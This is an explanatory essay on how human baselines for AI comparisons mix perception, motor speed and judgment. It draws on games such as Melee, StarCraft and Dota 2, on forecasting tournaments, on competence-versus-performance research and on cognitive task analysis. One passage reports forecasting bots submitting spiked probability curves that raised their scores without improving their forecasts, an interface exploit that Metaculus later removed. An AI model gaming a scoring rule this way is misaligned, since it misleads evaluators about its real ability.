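# Separating speed from judgment in human baselines for AI

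## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions, which researchers compare with an AI system's. Claims that a machine has matched or passed people at a task rest on such a baseline. But a person's score depends on how well they see what is in front of them, decide what to do, and carry it out with their hands. To learn whether a machine makes better decisions than people, researchers first have to separate the effect of decision-making on that score from the effects of perception and movement.

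A tournament match of *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fast fighting game from 2001, shows how difficult it is to separate speed from judgment. A professional known as Gravy lost to a program that had practised for two weeks, by eight kills to five, according to Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros-playing AI has taught itself*. The program's builders, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), list its results against ten ranked professionals in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The program outscored all ten, with 65 kills to 36 overall.

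The program's 65 to 36 score against human players doesn't show whether it chose better moves than they did. It read positions and velocities directly from the game's memory instead of a screen, and it could pick a new action every 33 milliseconds. An average person needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, according to the follow-up paper, *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018). The program's choices were also uneven. One player discovered that crouching at the edge of the stage made it stop attacking and eventually fall off the far side. The score could therefore reflect brilliant tactics, or mediocre tactics combined with very fast reactions.

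*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Melee agent won 240 of 244 games against fourteen earlier ones. The earlier agents' actions took effect after a delay of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 milliseconds), while the new agent had no added delay, and its builders write that they have not isolated the effect of this difference. The new agent also won all 68 games against an opponent without a delay, so reaction time can't be the whole explanation. Every opponent was a machine, so these results don't show how the agent compares with people.

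### Which people, which conditions, which summary

A system is usually called "human-level" if its score reaches the human baseline and "superhuman" if its score exceeds it. The meaning of both terms depends entirely on the baseline used, and baselines differ a great deal.

Human baselines differ first in who takes the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms. A system at the median matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone in it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing AI experiments, uses 24 researchers who have direct experience of their tasks and were recently at organisations such as OpenAI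 and the University of Oxford. A system could score above the adult median on such tasks and still fall well short of the researchers.

A human baseline also depends on how people were tested and paid. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The leading systems had beaten the human score on six of them. On almost every test, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered, in one case 3% of them. Workers on one reading test earned about $3.60 an hour. On another test, for which nobody had published the pay, people got 18.2% of the answers wrong, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor wages explain part of such results. Beating hurried, badly paid workers is weak evidence that a system reads better than people, though it may well do so.

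A human baseline also depends on how individual answers are combined. On one SuperGLUE test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human figure of 80% is an average of individual scores. Most of the other tests use a majority vote. If five people who are each right 80% of the time vote on every yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Real people tend to miss the same hard questions, so the gain would be smaller, but switching methods can still move the baseline by several points with the same people.

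Taking the best attempt raises the bar in a similar way. *TasteVal* sets its expert baseline at the best of at least two human attempts on each task. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above. The baseline therefore rises as the organisers recruit more people. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business users, two people attempted each task with an AI coding assistant and roughly four hours to work. The machine trailed the stronger person on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead, so the result depends on which person the machine is compared with.

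*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games without instructions, counts the actions a player needs and distinguishes three reference points. The first is an estimate of the fewest actions possible for someone who already knows the rules. The second combines the best first attempts at each level, which can come from different players, so it may not match any one person's performance. The third, the official baseline, is an upper median of people's first runs. Using this less demanding standard guards against anthropofabulation, Buckner's (2019) term in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* for scoring machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

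The term "superhuman" can be acceptable if its user defines it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) define it by their agent's record in an online strategy game. The agent came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings, came first again when they recomputed the ratings, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The game allows one action per half-second turn, which removes any advantage from a faster clicking rate, although a person still has to look, think and click within that half second. For work without a public player ranking, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) calls for evaluators to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

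### Perceiving, deciding, executing

A ball rolls into the road in front of a car. The driver has to notice it, decide whether to brake, swerve or carry on, and move a foot to the pedal. Most skilled responses have these parts, and the terms for them need to stay distinct:

- *Judgment*, or decision quality, is how good the chosen actions are, given what the chooser could know and do.
- *Execution* is carrying out a chosen action through hands, keys, pointer or controller (here, a foot and a pedal), with its speed and its errors.
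- *Perceptual-motor speed* is how fast a person takes in a signal and makes the movement that answers it, apart from the time spent choosing.

Burnell and colleagues similarly list perception, reasoning and the production of outputs, including movements, as separate faculties. They want evaluators to measure response speed as well, because it depends partly on thinking and partly on things like hardware. Their example is a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard correctly and in time.

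A total time cannot reveal the parts. If they run one after another,

total time = time to perceive + time to decide + time to execute,

and a stopwatch gives one number for three unknowns. Suppose, with invented figures, that two drivers both press the brake 1.5 seconds after the ball appears. One takes 0.4 seconds to see it, 0.8 to decide and 0.3 to move. The other takes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The first is a slow decider with quick feet, the second nearly the reverse, and the totals are identical. Real drivers complicate this further by overlapping the stages, for instance by lifting off the accelerator while still making up their minds. And none of these times bears on whether braking was the right choice with a truck close behind.

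Total scores also don't separate speed from judgment. Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, after failing to beat professionals a year earlier. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) credits stronger motors, a cut in ball-detection delay from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds, and training that rewarded the robot for anticipating the ball and getting into position early. These changes involve execution, perception and arguably judgment, but the match results don't show how much each contributed.

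*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) breaks down the results of an agent that scored 59.4% on the *ARC-AGI-3* games. The agent cleared 143 of 183 levels, and on those it typically needed 23% fewer actions than the human baseline. It failed the other 40, which the paper attributes more to perception than to planning. The agent was efficient once it understood a level, but the total alone would suggest that it played somewhat worse than people throughout.

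A difference in speed can also put the AI at a disadvantage. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play *StarCraft: Brood War*, a real-time strategy game. The ten best entries issued between 8 and 26 commands a minute, while top professionals at StarCraft games can approach 400. None played above beginner level, and the older models tended to treat the game as turn-based and lost their armies while they were still thinking. Their plans may have been poor, or may only have come too late. Command rate alone explains little even here, since the entry that won all 18 of its games issued about half as many commands a minute as another version of the same model, which lost four.

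### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists describe this problem using a distinction Noam Chomsky made in 1965 between *competence*, what a system is able to work out, and *performance*, what it shows under the constraints of a particular test. English speakers easily follow "the dog who bit the cat barked" but get lost when the sentence has several more clauses in the middle. They still know the grammar but have run out of working memory.

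The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using infants and chimpanzees as examples. Babies drop their favourite toys, which might suggest that they don't know unsupported things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists instead showed infants a puppet show in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which showed, without relying on hand control, that they knew unsupported things fall.

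Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers placed a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, his failure to learn syntax is much better evidence of a gap in language ability between chimpanzees and humans than a chimpanzee's failure to talk.

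Firestone writes mainly about image-recognition systems that fail where people succeed, and worries that critics read too much into the failures. In a contest of speed, physical limits hold back the human instead. The limits of Gravy's eyes and thumbs can hide his tactical sense, roughly as a baby's clumsy hands can hide its understanding of falling objects. The analogy is imperfect because quick thumbs are part of being good at Melee, whereas a steady grip isn't part of understanding gravity. Gravy's thumbs therefore belong in the baseline for a claim about who wins the game, but a claim about who judges better has to allow for them as a performance constraint.

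One of the three remedies Firestone describes is to put human limits on the machine. Tiny alterations to a photograph, invisible to people, can make an image classifier label a cat as a dog, and many researchers took this as proof that machines see very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers. The alterations that still fooled the classifiers gave the cat visibly dog-like features, and people who glimpsed the picture also called it a dog. Part of the supposed difference in how people and machines interpret images had therefore come from the limits of the human eye.

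In games, the equivalent is a delay or a cap on actions, like those DeepMind placed on its StarCraft II player AlphaStar. In a 2018 paper, Firoiu and colleagues gave Melee agents a delay of roughly 200 to 233 milliseconds and set them against a professional ranked 41st in the world. An ordinary agent lost 0–6, while agents that had learned to predict the next fraction of a second lost 3–5 and 2–5. These agents were different from the 2017 program and faced a different opponent over a handful of games, so the results don't measure how much the delay hurt the agents' play, but they do make it harder to credit the earlier wins to judgment alone.

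Researchers can also make the comparison fairer by placing the machine's limits on people. For example, image classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, and some confidently label a patch of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", which no person free to say anything would do unprompted. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from the same list, the participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. *TasteVal* applies a milder restriction. Its experts must work through the same AI coder, with the same computing and time budgets, and may not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This removes much of the difference in coding speed, so the comparison depends more on how well each side chooses what to try.

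When equal conditions would be unfair, Firestone's remaining remedy is to give each side a version of the task that suits it. Psychologists who study reward, for example, offer water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. In a recent AI example, *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public *ARC-AGI-3* games as text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, and people no longer had the advantage in number of actions that they had shown on the original games. This suggests that much of the human lead came from seeing the grid. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and translating them into text may remove part of the problem along with the visual obstacle.

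### Tools for the separation

These remedies require measurements to settle questions such as how long a delay to impose, how much time to allow for typing, and which moments in a match involved a decision. Four groups of methods help provide these measurements.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods that use interviews and observation to identify the decisions a person makes during a task. An analyst might replay the match with Gravy and ask what he noticed at each exchange and what else he considered doing. The keystroke-level model predicts how long an expert will take on a routine computer task by adding standard times for keystrokes, pointing, hand movements and mental preparation. Analysts can use it to estimate how much of an hour an office worker spends using the keyboard and mouse.

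Reaction-time models use the times and errors from many responses to similar signals to estimate how much of a typical response is spent choosing and how much is *non-decision time*, the time spent perceiving the signal and making the movement. Motor-control research measures how accuracy falls as people move faster. It can show that a timid-looking move was right for a player who would have fumbled the bolder one a third of the time.

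## Deciding what the comparison should show

Before using any of these tools, an evaluator has to decide which claim the baseline should support. "The machine beats people" can mean at least four things. Online chess with one minute per side shows how they differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person plays 40 moves in a game and needs half a second to drag each piece. Dragging pieces then takes 20 of the person's 60 seconds, while a chess program loses no time to it.

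- *Outcome claim: the machine gets better results in the task as it stands.* The evaluator needs game results under the usual conditions, against typical opponents. The 20 seconds stay in, because everyone who plays this format has to move the pieces.
- *Equal-time claim: the machine decides better in the same time.* Both sides need the same time to think, so the person should get the 20 seconds back, for instance from a clock that stops while a piece is moving.
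- *Ample-time claim: the machine decides better when both have ample time.* Each side needs so much time that more would hardly improve its moves. The evaluator can check this by testing several time limits and seeing where the results level off.
- *Efficiency claim: the machine reaches equal quality sooner or more cheaply.* The evaluator first has to show that the quality is equal, to within a margin chosen in advance, and then compare time and cost. The cost includes any hours people spend checking the machine's work.

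A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another. A chess program that plays mediocre moves instantly might win most one-minute games because its opponents run out of time, then lose to the same people over three hours. Its builders could truthfully advertise the one-minute results, but many readers would wrongly conclude that it understands chess better than its opponents. The Melee program's winning record likewise supports an outcome claim but none of the other three.

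### Seven dimensions of fairness

Once the evaluator has settled on a claim, they can list how the humans and the AI differ and ask which differences matter. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts the usual complaints about contests between people and game-playing programs into seven dimensions of fairness. Two of these, input and output, cover most of what separates speed from judgment.

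Input fairness means that both sides receive the same information in the same form. OpenAI's agents for Dota 2, a team battle game, could see the health and attack strength of every unit in view at all times, while a person has to click on each unit to read those numbers. DeepMind's AlphaStar at first observed the whole StarCraft II map at once, except for the areas that the game hides from every player. Its developers later made it move a camera as people do, and it then lost a live match to a professional it had previously beaten, although one match isn't enough to tell whether the camera was the reason. Having a program play from the pixels on the screen makes its input more like a person's, but differences remain because the human eye has a blind spot and poor resolution at the edges, and a program can judge much more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range.

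Output fairness means that both sides can act in the same ways, with the same speed, strength and precision. The Dota 2 agents specified an ability, a target and an offset, while a person needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. The agents' reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed them interrupting spells and coordinating powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans. Matching the reaction time had left the other differences in place.

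The remaining dimensions are:

- *Experience*: how much each side has practised. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played over 100 million games in training, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life, according to Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*
- *Knowledge*: access to facts that others have compiled, such as tables of chess openings.
- *Compute*: processing power. Energy use is one possible measure, but nobody can easily tell how much of a person's energy goes into the game and how much into staying alive.
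- *Psychology*: exposure to fear, fatigue and other states that make performance vary, which in practice affects only the human side.
- *Common sense*: background knowledge, for instance that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth collecting. In 2019 this strongly favoured people.

In contests between people, organisers write explicit rules about input and output, such as weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and mostly treat the other five as part of a player's skill. People praise a player who calculates further ahead than an opponent, but a machine that does the same may seem to have an unfair advantage. For a claim about decision quality, the custom in human contests looks like the better guide, because calculating further ahead, unlike clicking faster, is a way of deciding well.

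### Whether any comparison can be fair

People tend to call a contest unfair when something that shouldn't affect the game substantially favours one side. Physical strength should decide a weightlifting contest, for example, but not a chess match. Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) build robots that they hope will eventually challenge human soccer players, so in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?* they had to decide what should matter in soccer. They propose preserving the essence of the game. For example, a robot shouldn't run much faster than a person can, and robots should communicate only through sounds that people can hear. If the robots won under these limits, most people would agree that they had won at soccer rather than at a similar game.

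Canaan and colleagues argue that no such rules can make a comparison completely fair. An evaluator could try giving the human the machine's advantages. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used stored tables of openings and endgames and tried out future positions, so perhaps Kasparov should have had the same tables and some spare boards. But if outside aids count as part of a player's mind, the evaluator could eventually give the person the whole program, which would then be playing itself. Restricting the machine leads to an equally absurd result, because a critic can dismiss any technique it uses as mere calculation, until no achievement could count. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms.

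The argument works well against the claim it targets, that winning a game shows human-level intelligence. That claim covers everything a person can do, so every difference matters. A narrower claim requires controlling only the relevant differences, as an example from Canaan and colleagues shows. In AlphaGo's matches, a human assistant entered the board position and placed the stones. Giving the program a camera and a robot arm would have removed an obvious difference, but nobody would have thought it a better Go player. Buckner similarly ties fairness to the purpose of the comparison, and points out that an artificial system shouldn't be penalized for needing electricity or credited for coping with thin air. *When Are We Done with Games?* takes a practical version of this approach and assesses only whether the competitors' perception and movement are comparable.

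The narrower approach still requires agreement on which differences are relevant. Buckner warns that when people define a competence differently, they can mistake a disagreement about what matters for a disagreement about facts. Someone who thinks that gathering information is part of playing Dota 2 well will object to agents that see every unit's health without having to look for it. Someone interested only in how well the agents choose once they have the information may not mind, if the human players get it too. Both can be right, because they are assessing different claims. The evaluator can at least state the claim and the excluded differences before seeing any results, which makes it harder to change the question later.

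### Whether speed should count

Speed is often valuable outside games. Canaan and colleagues note that a very high action rate, which looks unfair in a match, could be extremely desirable in real-world work that needs many actions. They cite Haomiao Huang, who defended AlphaStar against the complaint that it controlled many units at once with inhuman efficiency. Huang argued that DeepMind's research is meant to help solve complex real problems, so it is good that the agent found a strategy that exploits its strengths. Speed is also part of many human skills, such as goalkeeping, where a player must reach the ball in time as well as know where to dive.

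On the other hand, speed can let the worse decision-maker win. Suppose a program picks the best available action 60% of the time and acts four times a second, while a person picks it 80% of the time and acts twice a second. The program makes 2.4 good choices a second and the person makes 1.6. If the number of good choices decides the game, the program wins even though its judgment is worse. Cook had a similar worry about Dota 2, where brilliance in team fights might make the agents seem better at the game as a whole than they were. Tournaments had disqualified players for using mice programmed to carry out several actions at once, and an article on the news site Motherboard called the agents' advantages "basically cheating" for that reason.

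Evaluators can settle most of this dispute by stating which claim the comparison is meant to support. Speed counts in full towards an outcome claim and is the subject of an efficiency claim. For an equal-time claim, fast thinking counts but fast movement doesn't, so the evaluator has to tell them apart. Neither should matter much for an ample-time claim. The goalkeeper remains a hard case for any claim about decisions, because the best place to stand depends on how quickly the goalkeeper can dive.

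### Obstacles on the machine's side

Removing irrelevant obstacles only for people would instead bias the comparison in their favor. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They argue that researchers readily treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability and overlook unrelated features of the test that could have caused the failure. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight.

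Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching a distant subject to its verb in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had been tested on.

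Limiting how much text a model can write before answering affects it much as a time limit affects a person. A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it has room to write out intermediate steps, like a student who needs pen and paper for a sum. A claim about how people and models compare with ample time therefore requires ample computation for the model as well as ample hours for the people.

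It is sometimes unclear which obstacles are unrelated to the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models couldn't do effectively without tools. Millière and Rathkopf agree, at least, that counting could explain the drop. The reply is reasonable if the claim is about seeing analogies, but much weaker if the claim is about solving unfamiliar puzzles unaided.

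Millière and Rathkopf also describe mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine that solves a problem differently from people doesn't really have the ability. They argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person does it that way.

Differences of this kind seem to be common. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, people's and agents' scores did not differ significantly. The researchers trained classifiers to tell people from agents on those 13 tasks. A classifier using only scores ranked a random person as more human than a random agent about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. This rose to 88% with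 features of how each participant behaved, such as whether they repeated a choice that had just been rewarded.

Equal scores, then, don't show that a machine decides the way people do. The behavioural differences matter mainly for claims about human-like thinking. They don't show that the machine decides worse, since it scored about as well on these tasks. Some of the measured features also concern execution, such as how precisely a click lands. The agents received screenshots and returned coordinates or choices, which software turned into clicks and key presses, so part of the difference could come from this setup. Screenshots may also have hurt the agents on other tasks. Many of the tasks on which they trailed people involved moving images, and Rmus and colleagues attributed this to the agents' reliance on still pictures, not to a fundamental inability.

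### Estimating how much execution could matter

Separating decisions from execution takes a lot of work, so an evaluator who wants to make a claim about decisions should first estimate the largest effect execution could have. This involves working out what share of people's time goes on seeing and moving, how many of their errors are slips of the hand, and how far their score could rise if both disappeared. If even a generous estimate falls far short of the gap between person and machine, execution can't explain the gap, and a rough allowance for it is enough. If the estimate is as large as the gap, the evaluator needs to separate the two fully.

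A comparison in Melee clearly needs to separate speed from judgment, because the program could choose several new actions before an average person had reacted at all. One-minute chess needs this too, because moving the mouse takes a third of the player's time. Forecasting hardly needs it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI bots give probabilities for future events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which the professionals had three days for each question. If one of them worked on a question for two hours and took a minute to enter the forecast, typing used less than 1% of the working time, so typing faster would have made no noticeable difference.

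*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals working as a team beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer round. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots' probability for it. If the professionals had given the outcome 50%, a gap of 0.26 points would mean that the bots gave it 49.87%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, which would mean that the bots gave it about 41%.

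The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. An efficiency claim would require evidence that the teams are equally good, and a statistical tie doesn't prove that. In the spring round, the professionals led by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The comparison also depends on who is on each team. Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

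Even in forecasting, the interface once gave the bots an advantage. On some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, bots could submit a curve with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, while people had to shape their curves by clicking on a screen. The spikes raised a bot's score without improving its forecast, so Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removed the advantage. An estimate of how much execution could matter should therefore include what each side's interface allows, as well as how fast people can use it.

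The other differences between the teams were in the information they had. In the spring round the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes before a question closed, possibly with fresher news. The tie is still much better evidence about judgment than a video game score would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, against people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. This does limit the claim, since a tie on events a few months away is weaker evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

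## Finding the decisions in skilled work: cognitive task analysis

A forecasting question contains one obvious decision, what probability to give, but a Melee match or a surgical operation contains many, and skilled people often make them while their hands are already moving. To compare the judgment of people and machines on such a task, evaluators first need a list of its decisions, which cognitive task analysis can produce. It grew out of task analysis, which at first dealt mostly with simple physical procedures. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* explains that the cognitive version adds the decisions and knowledge that an observer can't see.

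### Goals, subgoals and plans

A common starting point is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into subgoals. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for disease. Working from manuals, recordings and conversations with doctors, an analyst might divide the examination into four subgoals:

1. Prepare the patient and the equipment.
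2. Advance the tube to the far end of the bowel.
3. Inspect the bowel wall while withdrawing the tube.
4. Remove any polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous.

The analyst also writes a plan, which gives the order of the subgoals and the conditions for starting and ending them. Here the plan might be to do 1, 2 and 3 in order, and to do 4 whenever a polyp that is safe to remove appears. Each subgoal then gets its own subgoals and plan. The plan for passing a bend might be to push gently and, if the camera stops moving forward, to pull back and straighten the tube. Words like "if", "whenever" and "until" mark where the doctor has to judge something, so the plans contain a rough list of decisions.

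An analyst could keep splitting a task down to the movements of single muscles. John Annett and Keith Duncan, who introduced the method in 1967, proposed that the analyst stop dividing a step once the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is acceptably small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor mislays a swab once in 50 examinations and loses ten seconds finding another. The expected loss is a fifth of a second per examination, so the analyst can stop there. If pushing too hard tears the bowel once in 2,000 examinations, the error is much rarer, but the harm is serious enough to justify dividing the step further.

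An evaluator interested in judgment can also stop breaking down a task once the remaining steps involve no choices, because everything below that level is execution. Vedula, Malpani and colleagues (2016) studied this lower level in *Analysis of the Structure of Surgical Activity*. They split 135 recorded knots, tied by 18 surgeons, into manoeuvres and smaller gestures, and found that experts used fewer gestures. The number of gestures reflects how efficiently surgeons tie a knot, but it is little evidence of whether they know when to tie one. In computer work, the corresponding level consists of keystrokes and pointer movements.

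How a task should be broken down depends on whose work the machine would do. In vertebroplasty, doctors inject cement into a damaged vertebra. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* divides the procedure into 6 steps, with 21 smaller steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anesthetists. The anesthetists shared only 5 of theirs with the other two professions. The baseline for a machine that takes over the surgeon's part should therefore be built from the surgeon's list, even if the hospital records only how long the whole team took.

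### Interviewing people about a hard case

A plan may tell a doctor to pull back if the tube forms a loop, but it rarely explains how an experienced doctor notices the loop. The critical decision method is an interview technique for recovering such cues. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, the psychologist and two colleagues developed it during a project with fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. The interviewer goes over one incident several times:

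1. *Choose an incident.* The expert picks a real event that was out of the ordinary and in which their decisions mattered.
2. *Build a timeline.* The expert tells the story, and the interviewer puts the events in order, looks for gaps and marks each point where the expert could have acted differently.
3. *Probe the decision points.* At each one, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they expected to happen next, what they wanted to achieve and how long they had.
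4. *Ask what-if questions.* Would the expert have done the same if the smoke had been lighter? What might a beginner have missed?

*Sources of Power* (Klein, 1998) describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. He suddenly ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement he didn't know about. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but when questioned he described the cues. The water had less effect than he expected, the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and the fire was strangely quiet because the floor muffled it. An evaluator who recorded only his order to leave would have missed the perceptual skill behind it.

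The same kind of interview can uncover cues that experts haven't written down. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes a 1993 study of 22 experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests confirmed them. Some of the cues they relied on had not appeared in the nursing literature.

In the firefighter interviews, Klein and his colleagues examined 156 decision points and found signs that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. Usually the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and knew at once what to do. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. Experts who work this way may imagine how the action would turn out and look for another only if they foresee a problem.

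An expert who considered only one action may invent alternatives to satisfy a persistent interviewer. The analyst can avoid this by keeping separate lists of the actions the expert considered and the actions a competent person could have taken, and by getting the second list from other experts. Recognition-primed decisions still belong in a baseline for judgment, because a commander who chooses the right action without comparing options has judged well.

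### Thinking aloud

The critical decision method relies on memorable incidents, so it isn't well suited to routine work. For that, an analyst can ask people to think aloud as they work. In *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recorded 20 experienced doctors thinking aloud during colonoscopies. Thinking aloud works best when the task is slow enough to leave time for speech and doesn't already require the person to talk. A Melee player can't describe each choice as it happens, so the analyst has to ask about it during a replay.

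All these methods assume that people can report their own thinking, an assumption the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favored the one on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they often rely on a plausible theory instead of observing the real cause.

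K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can usually report what they are attending to while they do a task, or immediately afterwards. They do much worse when asked later why they acted, because they may never have attended to the reason. This supports asking a player "What were you looking at?" instead of "Why did you retreat?"

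The reply doesn't apply to every interview. The critical decision method often deals with events from months or years ago, and even when thinking aloud, experts won't mention cues they didn't notice. An evaluator can test a reported cue by removing or changing it. If a player says they attacked because an opponent's health was low, the evaluator can show them similar positions with the health display changed and see whether they choose differently. Thinking aloud can also slow people down, so timed trials should take place separately.

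### A table of decisions

The analyst can combine the results in a table with one row for each decision. The four decisions below come from a list in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008). The other entries are simplified illustrations, not medical guidance.

| Cue | Decision | Options | Action | Time available | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
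| Waste hides part of the bowel wall | Is the bowel clean enough? | Wash and continue; stop and rebook | Wash the area and suction the fluid | Minutes | Choosing |
| The picture slides backward as the doctor pushes | Has the tube formed a loop? | Keep pushing; pull back; move the patient | Pull back and straighten the tube | Seconds | Seeing |
| Resistance grows and the patient winces | How hard is it safe to push? | Push on; ease off; pull back | Adjust the force of the hand | A second or less | Doing |
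| A polyp's size and shape | Which kind of wire loop should cut it off? | Unheated; heated; refer to a specialist | Close the loop around the polyp | Minutes | Choosing |

To fill in the last column, the analyst can ask what would have prevented the mistake. If the doctor would have acted correctly once someone pointed out the cue, the mistake was in seeing. If they noticed the cue but picked a poor option, it was in choosing. If they picked a good option but their hand slipped, it was in doing. Some mistakes will fit more than one category, and the analyst should note this in the table.

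The column helps an evaluator decide how to test each decision. Doctors and a machine could choose a wire loop from the same photographs and notes without steering a tube, so the result would mostly reflect judgment. This method can't test the decision about force, because the safe amount depends partly on how finely a doctor can feel and control the tube. Skilled movement can also help people anticipate what will happen next, which makes some decisions even harder to separate from physical skill.

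A shorter method, applied cognitive task analysis, produces a similar table. *Lessons Learned from Customizing and Applying ACTA to Design a Novel Device* (2021) describes how the analyst draws a diagram of the task, asks what expertise it requires, walks the expert through a simulated case and then lists the difficult parts. The method's designers, Militello and Hutton, found it easy to use but thought it would yield more superficial information than the critical decision method. It also concentrates on demanding decisions, so analysts can overlook easier work that a machine might take over, as *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) points out. Starting from a full hierarchy of goals reduces that risk.

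### What experts leave out

Analysts need all this questioning because experts leave out much of what they do when they describe it. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all recognized in their department as outstanding teachers, while each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. The researchers had told the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. An analyst then reviewed the recordings, interviewed the surgeons and compiled checklists of steps and decisions from their answers. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned only 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points on the checklists, and had explained how to do 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps.

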